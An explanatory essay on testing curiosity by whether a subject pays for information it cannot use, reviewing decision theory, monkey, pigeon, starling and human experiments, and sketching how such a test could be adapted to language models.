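# Paying for Information One Cannot Use as a Test of Curiosity in AI Systems

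## What it means to pay for information one cannot use

Researchers often measure curiosity in people and animals by what a subject will give up to learn something useless. In the usual set-up, a computer has already determined whether a lottery ticket wins. Any winnings will arrive in a few seconds whatever the subject does, and the subject chooses only whether to give up part of them to hear the result now. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave 80 people this choice, with 20 cents at stake in each lottery, and the participants gave up real money for information that could not change the result. Monkeys and crows make similar trades, and people will also spend time and effort, or risk an electric shock, to satisfy their curiosity, as FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020) report in *The seductive lure of curiosity*.

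Someone who wants only money should refuse. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise or fall. The fee makes sense only for a client who expects to make more than $100 by trading on the answer, and a person holding a settled lottery ticket has no trade to make. So if she pays anyway, she seems to want the knowledge for its own sake, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by curiosity. (The psychology paper *Metacognition of curiosity* simply defines curiosity as the desire for information of this kind.)

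An experimenter could make the same offer to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is less clear what a purchase by the model would mean.

### What information is worth to someone who can use it

The *instrumental value* of a piece of information is the expected payoff from choosing after one learns it, minus the best expected payoff from choosing before. ("Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, each weighted by its probability.) In symbols, with *a* for an action and *s* for the signal the subject might receive:

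value = E[ max over *a* of E(payoff of *a*, given *s*) ] − max over *a* of E(payoff of *a*)

Suppose a person wins $10 if she correctly bets on the colour of a face-down card, which is equally likely to be red or black. If she bets without looking, she wins half the time, so the bet is worth $5 to her. If she can see the card first, she always wins, so the bet is worth $10. Seeing the card is therefore worth the $5 difference, and she should pay up to that much for it.

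Now suppose she has already bet on red and can't change her bet when somebody offers to show her the card a minute early. Half the time she'll learn that she has won $10 and half the time that she has won nothing, so her winnings average $5 whether or not she looks. The value of looking is 5 − 5 = 0. She knows as little about the card as she did when she could still choose her bet, but now she can't act on what she learns.

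The formula also covers information that is less decisive than a look at the card, as most information in real life is. In *Common neural code for reward and information value*, Kobayashi and Hsu (2019) showed people lotteries with one possible gain and one possible loss, say +$9 and −$6, which they could accept or reject. At first the two outcomes looked equally likely, but for a fee people could find out which was more probable. Suppose the likelier outcome has a 5/6 chance, and the person values each dollar equally. Without the information she should accept, for an average gain of $1.50. If she buys the information and learns that the gain is likelier, accepting is worth $6.50 on average. If she learns that the loss is likelier, accepting would lose her $3.50 on average, so she rejects and gets nothing. She is equally likely to learn either, so the informed choice is worth $3.25 on average.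 The information is therefore worth $1.75, and she should turn it down at a fee of $2.

If the loss is $1 instead of $6, the lottery is still worth about 67 cents on average even after bad news. She therefore accepts the lottery whatever she hears, and the information has no instrumental value, though it would still tell her a good deal about her chances. Kobayashi and Hsu make the same point with a weather forecast, which matters more to somebody choosing between a hike and a book indoors than to somebody who has already decided to stay in. Information can be useless either because no choice remains or because nothing a person might learn would change the choice. It can't have negative instrumental value, at least on this simple accounting, since a person can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

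*Non-instrumental information* is information that cannot improve any decision the subject still has to make. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every remaining decision. If the lottery prize were a million dollars, hearing the result a week early would help with many decisions, such as whether to sign a lease. Many popular tests of animal curiosity fail the condition for similar reasons. *Comparative curiosity*, a paper on great apes and children, points out that an ape who tries an unfamiliar food learns something about the food that it can use later.

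What the subject believes also matters. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe a monkey that works at a colour-discrimination task to get a look around its surroundings. The monkey may be curious, or it may expect the view to reveal something it can act on. In the second case, it is working for a practical benefit, even if none comes. This is why Bennett and colleagues told their participants explicitly that the outcomes were predetermined and that their choice did not affect the odds.

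An appetite for information one cannot use may still be useful in the long run. In *To know or not to know?*, a review of the animal research, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) think it likely that such an appetite helps animals build a richer picture of the world and solve problems later. A creature might come to want information in general because information is so often useful, and then still want it in the unusual laboratory case where it isn't. The test is meant to detect that desire, whatever its origin.

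Researchers could instead let people buy useful information and see whether they overpay. Kobayashi and Hsu did roughly that. Their subjects' purchases followed the information's instrumental value quite closely, but a model that also included the pleasure or dread of anticipating an outcome predicted the purchases better. Because both motives affected the same choices, separating them required a mathematical model of each subject's preferences. With a locked bet, the information has no instrumental value by construction, so researchers don't need to subtract it.

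### Why the information should cost something

If looking is free, a subject who cares only about money has no reason to prefer looking or not looking, so any small thing can decide the choice, such as boredom, a habit of pressing the left-hand button, or looking being the default. A subject who looks every time it is free has given up nothing, so her choice is consistent with a strong desire to know and with almost none. A free offer is probably even weaker evidence of curiosity in a chatbot, because yes is the agreeable answer to "would you like to see the result?"

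A price of one dollar changes this. With the bet locked on red, a person who pays gains $9 if the card is red and loses $1 if it's black. If she declines, she gets $10 or nothing. Paying leaves her a dollar worse off either way, which makes it a *dominated choice*, one that does worse than an available alternative whatever happens. No belief about the cards could make paying a good way to earn money, so if she has understood the offer and still pays, something other than money is influencing her choice.

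Payment also gives experimenters a number, the subject's *willingness to pay*, which is the most she will give up for the information. An experimenter can estimate it by adjusting the price until she buys half the time, a point known as the *indifference price*. Unlike a rating of "very interested", this number can be compared between high and low stakes, or between one subject and another. *Real or bogus*, a study of why people fall for phishing emails, measured each participant's curiosity as the amount she would pay to learn which of several lotteries had determined her earnings. Participants who were more curious by this measure did worse on a quiz about online security. Testing for this correlation requires a measure of curiosity that varies from person to person and doesn't depend on people's opinions of themselves.

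However, payment shows only that the subject wants something about the informative option, not what it wants. People might pay to end an unpleasant wait or to enjoy good news sooner. A pigeon might peck at a key because it has learned to associate one of the lights that follow with food. Ajuwon and colleagues regard paying for information as a particularly good case for curiosity, but still describe how far these choices reflect it as "actively debated". An *uninformative control* partly addresses this problem. It has the same price, wording and form as the informative option but reveals nothing. If the subject buys it just as often, the purchases had little to do with finding out.

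*Comparative curiosity* objects that so strict a standard applies only in very specific scenarios, which seems right. Most of what people call curiosity, such as taking a radio apart or wandering down an unfamiliar street, is either free or possibly useful. A subject who won't pay a dollar may still be curious enough to pay fifty cents, so we learn much less from a refusal than from a purchase.

### Drives, imitation and language models

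The economist George Loewenstein told Nautilus (*Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know*, 2016) that the urge to learn is on a par with the drives to eat, drink and reproduce. Kidd and Hayden similarly define curiosity as "a drive state for information". They keep this definition loose on purpose, because it is hard for an observer to tell whether an animal wants information for its own sake or for what it might bring.

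For the purposes of the test, a *drive* is a lasting disposition to value finding things out, which competes with other goals and guides behaviour across situations. *Navigating Knowledge*, a developmental psychology study of how children learn words, makes a related distinction between state curiosity, the momentary kind that a puzzling toy sets off, and trait curiosity, which is a stable feature of the child. A single purchase is at most evidence of state curiosity. To identify a drive, one would want to see the subject pay on different days, for different sorts of answers, and at the expense of its other goals.

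*Imitation* is producing the choice a curious person or character would make, because training made that output likely. Similarly, an actor playing a nosy detective opens a sealed letter because that is in the script, and he may not care what the letter says. Imitation of this kind is a concern with language models, unlike pigeons, because the models were trained on an enormous number of stories about curious people.

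A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next *token*, typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation. The starting text, called the *prompt*, includes the user's question and any instructions from whoever runs the system. Many current models also write out lengthy working before they answer, and can call on tools such as a search engine, whose results are added to the text before the model continues.

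Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting a very large body of mostly human writing. At this stage, it can continue a physics lecture as easily as a quarrel between siblings. Developers then shape it into an assistant with a set character, in a stage called *post-training*, by showing it examples of the replies they want and reinforcing the outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. If the examples show a warm, inquisitive manner and the raters favour it, the model will acquire that manner.

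So when a model writes that it is fascinated by a question, there are at least two explanations that involve no drive: people constantly write such sentences, and post-training may have made them more likely. The model also gives up nothing by writing them. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), a study of curiosity in chatbots, deals with part of this problem by having annotators check whether a model asks at least one question that actually seeks information. For example, a model responding to a remark about the rituals around Brazilian football gets credit if it asks which traditions are popular, but not if it only says "I'm intrigued by" the vibrant culture and then describes it.

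That is a better measure than counting enthusiastic adjectives, but a model gives up nothing by asking a question in a chat. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), which measures the curiosity models express in conversation, found in a study with human participants that reflective and exploratory questions from a model can encourage continued curiosity. A developer who wants engaged users therefore has a reason to train a model to ask such questions, whether or not the model has any use for the answers.

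Asking the model directly does not solve this problem. Ajuwon and colleagues note that people, unlike animals, can report on their own curiosity. A model can produce such reports fluently and in any quantity, but they are open to the same two explanations as the fascination. *Metacognition of curiosity* found that even people underestimate how strongly useless information will attract them.

### The test in four steps

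Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, repeat three criteria they had earlier proposed for calling an animal curious. The animal gives up reward for information, and the information brings it no immediate benefit. The third criterion, as *Comparative curiosity* spells it out, is that the amount the animal will pay goes up and down with the amount of information on offer. A version for language models needs much the same ingredients and one extra precaution:

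1. Choose information that the model cannot use, either for the task in front of it or for anything it will do later in the same session. The result of a locked bet is the pattern to copy.
2. Attach a cost that matters to the model. A *stated cost* exists only as words in the prompt, such as points deducted from a score nobody uses. A *real cost* takes away something the model needs for its task, such as tokens, steps or tool calls.
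3. Check that the model responds to the price at all, by raising it and seeing whether purchases fall.
4. Estimate the indifference price, and compare it with the price for an uninformative control.

The third step is an extra precaution for models. Nobody needs to establish that a thirsty monkey minds giving up juice. But a model might buy the information whether it cost one point or a thousand because the number made no difference to its output, in which case the price it paid would measure nothing.

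As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that requires a language model to give something up for information it provably cannot use. Anyone who wants to run the whole test has to assemble it from studies that each supply one part, such as whether models trade points against other things or how they use a limited number of steps.

Suppose someone runs the test and a model passes. It buys the result of the locked bet at a low price but not at a high one, and it doesn't buy the uninformative control. The model might behave this way because it has a drive to find things out, or because it has learned from many examples how a curious person with a limited budget behaves, including when such a person decides the answer isn't worth the money.

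## How monkeys and pigeons pay for advance information

A pigeon has to learn from experience that its choice won't affect the outcome, over hundreds of trials in which food arrives just as often whatever it chooses to look at. Psychologists have run experiments of this sort for almost 75 years. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, the work began with the discovery that pigeons and rats will learn an action, called an *observing response*, whose only effect is to turn on a signal of whether food is coming. Later experimenters made the animals give something up for the signal, and then had to work out what the animals valued about it.

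### The two-colour task

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus monkeys a choice that works as follows:

1. Two coloured targets appear on a screen, one on the left and one on the right. The monkey picks one by moving its eyes to it.
2. A cue appears. If the monkey picked the informative colour, the shape of the cue shows whether the coming drink of water will be big or small. If it picked the other colour, the shape is random and means nothing.
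3. A few seconds later the monkey gets its drink. Big and small drinks are equally likely whichever colour it picked.

Within a few days both monkeys strongly preferred the informative colour. One chose it about 80% of the time and the other close to 100%.

The information did not get the monkeys more water, but it might have made the water more enjoyable, for instance by letting a monkey tense its cheeks in time for a large gulp. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version, in which a later cue revealed the size of the drink in every trial. Now a monkey could prepare whichever colour it chose, and its choice affected only how soon it found out. Both monkeys still chose to find out immediately.

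The experimenters also recorded 47 cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire in a burst when an animal's prospects of food or water turn out better than it expected. Many of these cells responded more to the informative target than to the random one, and the difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka conclude that the same cells signal both water and information as rewards. But the cells might respond the same way if the monkey were merely looking forward to the shape that means a big drink. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not settle how the information gets its value. It also does not show how much the monkeys valued the information, since they gave up nothing to get it.

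### A price in water

In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) tested whether monkeys would give up water for advance information. The monkeys chose between two gambles for water, and the length of a bar on the screen showed the size of each prize, as Indiana Public Media's *Gambling Monkeys* explains. One gamble revealed right away whether the monkey had won, while the other made it wait several seconds to find out.

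Varying the two prizes separately lets experimenters measure how much reward a monkey will give up for the information. Suppose that both gambles win half the time, and that the one with the late result has a prize of 100 drops. If the informative gamble also offers 100 drops, a monkey that wants to know will choose it nearly every time. The experimenters can then lower the informative gamble's prize to 90, 80 or 70 drops and see how the monkey's choices change. If it picks each gamble equally often when the informative one offers 80 drops, it is giving up 20 drops per win. Since it wins half the time, its indifference price is 10 drops per gamble on average.

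Monkeys still chose the informative gamble when its winnings were up to 25% smaller, according to Innovations Report's *Curious Monkeys Share Our Thirst for Knowledge*. Hayden called this figure "really surprising". The monkeys were also keener to know the result when more water was at stake, which a mere habit of picking the informative gamble would not explain.

The monkeys weighed water and information together when choosing, so more of one could make up for less of the other. Blanchard and colleagues looked for the same combination in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in valuing options, but found that neurons there represented water and information separately.

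### Birds that give up most of their food

Pigeons and starlings give up far more of their reward for advance information. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the usual pigeon experiment, in which a hungry bird chooses between two options. On 20% of trials, the informative option leads to a signal that food will come in ten seconds, and on the other 80% it leads to a signal that no food will come. The uninformative option leads to food 50% of the time, and the signal the bird sees while it waits doesn't indicate whether food will come. Stagner and Zentall, among others, found that pigeons prefer the informative option.

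A pigeon that always chooses this way eats on 20% of trials, which is 60% less food than it could have had. If it chose at random, it would eat on 35% of trials. The effect does not depend on these particular odds. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes pigeons that preferred an option worth two pellets on average to a certain three pellets, as long as the smaller option came with a signal of how much food to expect.

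(Strictly speaking, the pigeon's choice is not dominated. On any one trial the lean option might deliver food when the rich one would have failed to. But over hundreds of trials the bird is practically certain to lose a great deal.)

In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) repeated the experiment with six starlings. They made the informative option steadily worse, while the uninformative option still rewarded the birds half the time.

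| Chance of food from the informative option | How often the starlings chose it | Share of available food lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 15% | Almost always | 70% |
| 10% | Almost always | 80% |
| 5% | About 75% | 67.5% |
| 0% | They switched to the other option | Little or none |

To check whether the starlings had misunderstood the odds, Vasconcelos and colleagues let them choose directly between the colours that normally appeared after a choice. The birds picked the colour that meant certain food over one that meant a 50% chance of food in 83% to 89% of trials, and picked the colour that meant no food over a 50% colour in only 4% to 6%. So they knew what each colour meant and preferred better odds when choosing between the colours directly.

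These payments are almost too large to be good evidence of curiosity. As the chance of food falls from 20% to 10%, the informative option costs more, and there is also less to find out, because the bird can already be fairly sure that it will get nothing. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When the chance of food drops from 20% to 10%, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits, yet the starlings went on choosing the informative option almost every time. A subject that valued the option for the amount of information it gave would presumably have begun to lose interest. Rats do stop choosing the informative option when they have to give up a lot for it, according to Ajuwon and colleagues.

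Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the starlings' behaviour by how birds find food in the wild. A predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else. If a full chase takes ten seconds and we ignore the time spent finding prey, a bird that can tell immediately which chases will fail, and abandons them, spends ten seconds per meal, whether it succeeds on 20% of chases or 5%. A bird that can't tell in advance and succeeds half the time spends twenty seconds per meal. In the wild, then, prey that gives an early signal provides food twice as fast, and the odds of catching it hardly matter. In the laboratory, the starling has to wait the full ten seconds even after a signal that no food is coming, but it may have no mechanism for counting that time, because its ancestors never needed one.

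This explanation correctly predicts that information loses its appeal if it comes too late to save time. When another group of starlings saw the informative colours only at the end of the ten-second wait, they almost never chose that option.

If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, the starlings lose a lot of food without really trading it for information, because they don't count the time they waste against the informative option. An experimenter who used the lost food to measure how much the birds value information would then be relying on a loss the birds never considered.

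### Good news or information?

An animal can also prefer the informative option without wanting information. A signal that reliably comes before a reward can become rewarding in itself, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*. For example, a dog may get excited at the rustle of a treat bag. The pigeon's informative option sometimes produces a signal that food is certain, and the other option never does. If this good-news signal attracts the bird more than the bad-news signal puts it off, the bird will choose the informative option just to see the good-news signal.

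For this to work, the appeal of a signal has to grow faster than the odds it stands for. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, set it equal to the square of the chance of reward in some of their simulations. Suppose that the reward comes half the time. The informative option then leads to a signal with an appeal of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The uninformative option always leads to a signal with an appeal of 0.5² = 0.25. The animal therefore prefers the informative option, even though nothing in the formula refers to information. If the appeal simply equalled the chance of reward, both options would average 0.5 and the preference would disappear. (The pigeons' odds require a steeper curve, since squares give 0.2 for the informative option and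 0.25 for the other. Cubes give 0.2 and 0.125.)

This explanation fits pigeons rather well. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons do not seem motivated to get information when only the bad outcomes have a clear signal. Yet if food either comes or doesn't, such a signal is fully informative, because its absence means that food is coming.

Other species fit this explanation less well. Rats prefer the informative option even without a conspicuous good-news signal. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the good-news colour for one group of starlings. These birds at first preferred the option that gave more food, but after a few sessions they chose the informative one about 98% of the time. The blank key before food might have acquired some appeal, though it was much less noticeable than a coloured light.

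In *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025), Ajuwon and colleagues report that goldfish learned how the task worked but showed no preference for advance information. Learning to associate signals with food is common across the animal kingdom, so if that learning were always enough to produce the preference, the goldfish should have shown it too.

A related explanation is that animals and people enjoy looking forward to good things. Iigaya and colleagues (2020) built a model of this in *The value of what's to come*. In the model, somebody who hears that she has won a prize can savour it until it arrives. Savouring alone doesn't explain why she would want to hear early. If she has an even chance of winning, full enjoyment half the time averages out to the same as the half enjoyment she would get every time without the news. The model therefore adds that the surprise of good news makes the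 wait more enjoyable. In brain scans, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex followed the pleasure of anticipation that the model predicted, and activity in the hippocampus followed its measure of surprise.

The behaviour of the starlings given late information also fits this model, since news that comes at the last moment leaves no time to savour it. It fits a simple dislike of uncertainty too, because late news does not shorten the time a bird spends not knowing. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a case where they predict different choices.

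### Separating uncertainty from good news

Daddaoua and colleagues tested whether two monkeys would look for advance information about a reward. Each trial began with a cue that signalled a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of reward. Three white patches then appeared, one of which hid a second cue that showed for certain whether the reward was coming. A monkey could uncover a patch by holding its gaze there for 300 milliseconds, but it did not have to look for the cue. The outcome came at a fixed time and did not depend on where the monkey looked.

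A monkey that wants to resolve uncertainty should search after the 50% cue but not after the other two, which leave no uncertainty to resolve. If it instead likes seeing good-news cues, it should search most after the 100% cue, when the hidden cue is certain to be good.

Both monkeys searched most after the 50% cue, so the appeal of good-news cues cannot be the whole explanation. But they searched considerably more after the 100% cue than after the 0% cue, although neither cue left them anything to learn. They apparently wanted both to find out the outcome and to see good news.

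Daddaoua and colleagues simulated the task with an artificial agent that could receive three kinds of reward: the reward at the end of the trial, a reduction in entropy, and the sight of a good-news cue. With only the final reward, the agent hardly searched. With the entropy reward but not the cue reward, it searched equally little after the 0% and 100% cues. With the cue reward but not the entropy reward, it never searched more after the 50% cue than after the 100% cue, even when it valued the sight of the good-news cue more than the final reward. The agent reproduced the monkeys' pattern only when it received all three. This doesn't prove that the monkeys' brains combine the same three quantities, and Daddaoua and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated reward function might also fit.

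The simulations included a simple form of anticipation, in which the appeal of a good-news cue depended on the time left until the reward. This did not change the result. It is weaker evidence against the model of Iigaya and colleagues, because the simulated anticipation left out surprise. Good news can surprise a monkey after a 50% cue but not after a 100% cue, so savouring that increases with surprise might also lead the monkey to search most after the 50% cue.

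The monkeys did not seem to be searching because they thought they had to find the hidden cue to get the reward. Daddaoua and colleagues measured when the monkeys licked the spout. After a 100% cue, a monkey licked in anticipation whether or not it had found the second cue, so it evidently expected the reward either way. After the 50% cue, one monkey uncovered nothing on 8.6% of trials and the other on 56.5%, which would be odd if they believed that their drink depended on finding the cue. They also did not seem to be searching in order to time their licking. When the experimenters placed the spout inside one monkey's mouth, so that it didn't need to lick in advance, it searched in the same pattern.

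Li, Daddaoua and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, obtained similar results with a single hidden cue. They described each monkey's willingness to uncover it with a regression, which in outline was:

willingness to look = constant + *a* × (chance of reward) + *b* × (uncertainty)

The chance of reward was 0, 0.5 or 1, and uncertainty was 1 when that chance was 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A positive *a* means the monkey looked more when good news was more likely. A positive *b* means it looked more after the 50% cue than the chance of reward could account for. Both numbers were positive on average for both monkeys, and *b* was positive in every session. One monkey was more sensitive to uncertainty and the other to good news. Daddaoua and Gottlieb worked on both studies, so the confirmation is not entirely independent.

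Brain recordings also suggest that uncertainty plays a separate role. White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, recorded 154 neurons that distinguished uncertain rewards from certain ones. In 65 of them, the response to uncertainty changed as the monkey waited for an informative cue, but not in the same way before an uninformative one. Neurons that merely anticipated good news should have responded most when a reward was certain. Disrupting this network with drugs also made the monkeys less motivated to seek information, so its activity seems to help cause that behaviour.

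The best evidence that animals want to resolve uncertainty, rather than to see good news, therefore comes from rhesus monkeys, and Ajuwon and colleagues reach the same judgement. However, the experiments with hidden cues required only the effort of looking, and the experiment in which monkeys gave up water did not separate the two motives in this way. The monkeys probably gave up some of that water to resolve uncertainty, but these results don't show how much.

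### Capuchins that did not look

Some monkeys don't take an interest in what they could find out. In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* (2014), Edwards, Rottman and colleagues gave four capuchins a machine and pairs of unfamiliar toys. One toy in each pair activated the machine, which made a mechanical dog light up and squeak. If the grape dispenser was attached, the monkey also got a grape. For the first 30 seconds of each trial, the experimenters kept the dispenser detached, so a monkey could try the toys but could not get a grape. Then they attached it and let the monkey choose one toy.

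The capuchins tried an unfamiliar toy during the first 30 seconds in only 4 of 60 trials. After the experimenters spent a session prompting them to try the toys, the monkeys did so in 2 of 20 more trials. Edwards and colleagues conclude that monkeys, unlike people, do not learn for learning's sake.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Before the test, the capuchins had to pass a training stage by not placing toys on the machine while the dispenser was off. The experimenters then counted not placing toys during the test as a lack of curiosity. The training toys were familiar, so the monkeys had nothing to learn from them, but they could easily have learned a broader rule that the machine isn't worth touching unless the dispenser is on.

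The information could also help a monkey win a grape a few seconds later, so the capuchins had a practical reason to look, in addition to any curiosity. That would make their indifference more striking, but they may not have known how to use what they saw. After the prompted trials they chose the right toy only 8 times out of 15, about as often as they would have by guessing.

The successful experiments are narrow, however, because the rhesus monkeys, pigeons and starlings mostly learned about food or drink they were about to receive. Ajuwon and colleagues argue that a genuinely curious animal should also want to know about things it cannot consume, and few experiments have offered such information. Wang and Hayden's experiment is a partial exception, because their monkeys sought information about what they would have won from the option they turned down.

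### What a model experiment needs to copy

The animal results are credible largely because the experimenters ruled out more ordinary explanations one at a time. Most of those explanations have counterparts for a language model.

| Duller explanation | How experimenters dealt with it in animals | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The subject favours a position or a colour | Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka randomised the positions, then swapped the meanings of the colours, and the monkeys switched | The model favours the first option in the prompt, or a particular label |
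| It does not know what the options do | Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mixed in trials with only one option, and Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the colours directly | The model has misread the rules, or has lost track of them in a long prompt |
| It thinks that looking will improve the outcome | Daddaoua and colleagues compared licking with and without the second cue | The model assumes that anything on offer must help with the task |
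| It has to choose one of the options anyway | Daddaoua and colleagues let the monkeys skip the search | The prompt gives the model no natural way to decline |
| It likes seeing something new | Li and colleagues made new patterns equally likely after every first cue | The model tends to request any extra text, whatever the text contains |
| It prefers the option but would give up nothing for it | Blanchard and colleagues offered less water with the information | The model says yes because yes costs it nothing |

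Position bias is not a remote possibility even in animals. Vasconcelos and colleagues had to exclude one starling because it consistently favoured one side.

Daddaoua and colleagues' method would also be easy to adapt. An experimenter could tell a model that a sealed result has a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of being a win, then offer to reveal it at the same price and in the same words each time. If the model understands the odds and still buys as often at 100% as at 50%, it isn't paying to resolve uncertainty about the result.

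## How people pay with money, effort, pain and time

People in experiments have paid money, squeezed a handle, endured painful heat on their forearms and waited to get information they could not use. Similar experiments on animals usually use fewer methods. Each method suggests a test one might give a language model, but each has weaknesses.

### Money

In the lottery experiments by Bennett and colleagues, a participant has an even chance of winning 20 cents on each trial. While she waits for the result, she watches one of two sets of five cards turn over, usually at one card every three seconds. In the informative set, mostly black cards mean she has won and mostly red cards mean she has lost. In the other set, the colours are random. Both sets look the same and take the same time, so the random set is a good control. The informative set costs 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters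 deduct from her winnings.

A participant who loses the lottery therefore pays nothing. Bennett and colleagues arranged this so that nobody could lose money by looking, since a fear of losses might have put people off. Buying is still a bad deal, because it never leaves her better off and costs her up to 5 cents whenever she wins. (This is slightly weaker than a dominated choice, since buying makes no difference after a loss.)

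In the first experiment, 40 participants each made 112 choices. They chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings on average. Someone who bought every time would have given up about 11%. Most people took the information when it was free, and they bought it less often at each higher price, though some still bought it at 5 cents. They did not buy significantly less over the course of the experiment, which they might have done if they were only checking what the cards meant.

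Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues repeated the task in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) and analysed the choices of 22 people. Participants again bought the information less often as its price rose. They chose it 39% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 15% to 100%.

Bennett and colleagues compared two models of the choices in their first experiment. In one, people care only about money. The other adds a dislike of staying uncertain by multiplying the value of each stage of the wait by e^(−*kH*), where *H* is the entropy at that stage and *k* measures how much the person dislikes uncertainty.

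To see how this leads to a price, suppose the wait has only one stage. With the random cards, an even chance of 20 cents is worth 10 cents on average, but the one bit of entropy reduces this to 10e^(−*k*). With the informative cards, the participant knows the result either way, so her average is simply (20 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the price. She should buy if

*c* < 20(1 − e^(−*k*))

Someone with a *k* of 0.1 would pay up to 1.9 cents, so she would buy at 1 cent but not at 3. With a *k* of 0.2 she would pay up to 3.6 cents, and with a *k* of 0 she would pay nothing. The full model applies the penalty after every card and allows for some randomness in people's choices.

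The model with the uncertainty penalty fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than the money-only model did, even after a correction for its extra parameter. That isn't very surprising, because the money-only model can explain a purchase only as a mistake. More importantly, Bennett and colleagues point out that a model with a bonus for information instead of a penalty for uncertainty could predict the same choices. We therefore can't tell from people's purchases whether information attracts them or uncertainty bothers them.

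### Checking that buyers know the information is useless

Someone might also buy useless information because she hasn't noticed that it is useless. *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) describes an experiment by Tversky and Shafir in which most students gave up a discount on a holiday so they could decide whether to go after getting an exam result. Once they knew the result, most said they would have gone whether they passed or failed. They may have assumed the result would matter without asking themselves what they would do in each case.

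Eliaz and Schotter designed a game to test for this kind of confusion:

1. A computer picks one of two urns at random. In one version, the first urn has 100 balls marked A, and the second has 60 marked A and 40 marked B.
2. The computer draws a ball from that urn and puts $20 in the box with the matching letter.
3. The participant can pay to learn which urn the computer picked.
4. She chooses a box and keeps the $20 if it's there.

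Box A is the better choice whichever urn the computer picked, so knowing the urn can't improve her decision. Yet 18 of 23 people paid 50 cents to find out. At $2, 10 of them paid, and at $4, 8 did. Everyone in this group went on to choose box A. (The experimenters had given each participant $4 that she could spend on fees or keep, and people may part more easily with money they have just been given.)

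Another 21 people had to say which box they would choose for each urn before they could buy the answer. Eleven of them still paid the 50 cents, even though all eleven had said they would choose box A in both cases and so had just worked out that the answer wouldn't change their choice.

Some people in the first group may still have been confused. The share who paid fell from 78% to 52%, but with about 20 people in each group, that drop could be chance or a real effect. It would be too generous to attribute all of the original 78% to a wish to know, but the 52% are hard to explain as confusion.

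A third group of 21 people chose a box first and could then pay to learn the urn. Only one paid 50 cents. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people pay to feel confident in a decision while they are making it, and lose interest once they have made it. Some participants gave similar reasons, and one wrote, "what I bought was a sense of security". The result also makes it less likely that people in the first group paid merely because the experimenters offered them the chance, since the third group got the same offer.

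This is a problem for testing curiosity with a locked bet, because the third group's bets were locked and almost nobody paid. But participants in Bennett and colleagues' experiments paid repeatedly, even though they had no decision to feel confident about. The length of the wait may explain the difference. Eliaz and Schotter paid people immediately after they chose a box, so the information saved them very little time in suspense, whereas Bennett's participants waited 18 seconds. When Eliaz and Schotter delayed the result in a small follow-up, more people paid, but the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

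They also gave 24 new people the same offer 20 times in a row. These participants bought the information about a third of the time, with no significant decline over the 20 offers. Half of them never bought it, and few bought it at close to the average rate.

All these people spent real money. Bennett and colleagues give less weight to an earlier survey in which people only said they would pay, because hypothetical choices often differ from real ones. A cost that is only stated in a prompt raises much the same doubt.

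### Effort

Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, let 26 people squeeze a handle to learn the result of a lottery early. Each trial was a lottery with nine cards, and participants won 10 cents if most of the cards were the winning colour. Some cards were face up at the start, so the chance of winning varied from trial to trial. Seeing the rest early required a squeeze at one of six levels, from 13% to 78% of the participant's maximum force. Declining still required a squeeze at the lowest level, and participants learned the result at the end either way.

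People were less likely to choose to see the cards when doing so took a harder squeeze, and more likely when the result was uncertain or when they had a better chance of winning.

The same people did another task in which they squeezed for money. They could have 1 cent for the easiest squeeze or between 2 and 10 cents for one that was usually harder. This showed how much each person minded squeezing when there was nothing to find out, which let Goh and colleagues put the value of information and the cost of effort on the same scale. Their best model was, in outline:

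value = money − *k*ₑ × effort² + *k*ᵢ × uncertainty removed + *k*w × (chance of winning − 0.5)

The average values were 7.75 for *k*ₑ, 3.01 for *k*ᵢ and 0.60 for *k*w. With these values, and with uncertainty measured in natural logarithms, the formula gives seeing the cards a value of about 2.1 cents at even odds, 1.1 cents when the chance of winning is 90%, and 0.6 cents when it is 10%. At even odds, a person with these average values would be indifferent between seeing the cards and not seeing them if it took a squeeze of a little over half her maximum strength. These figures are rough, because people differed a good deal and some parameter estimates were much more precise than others.

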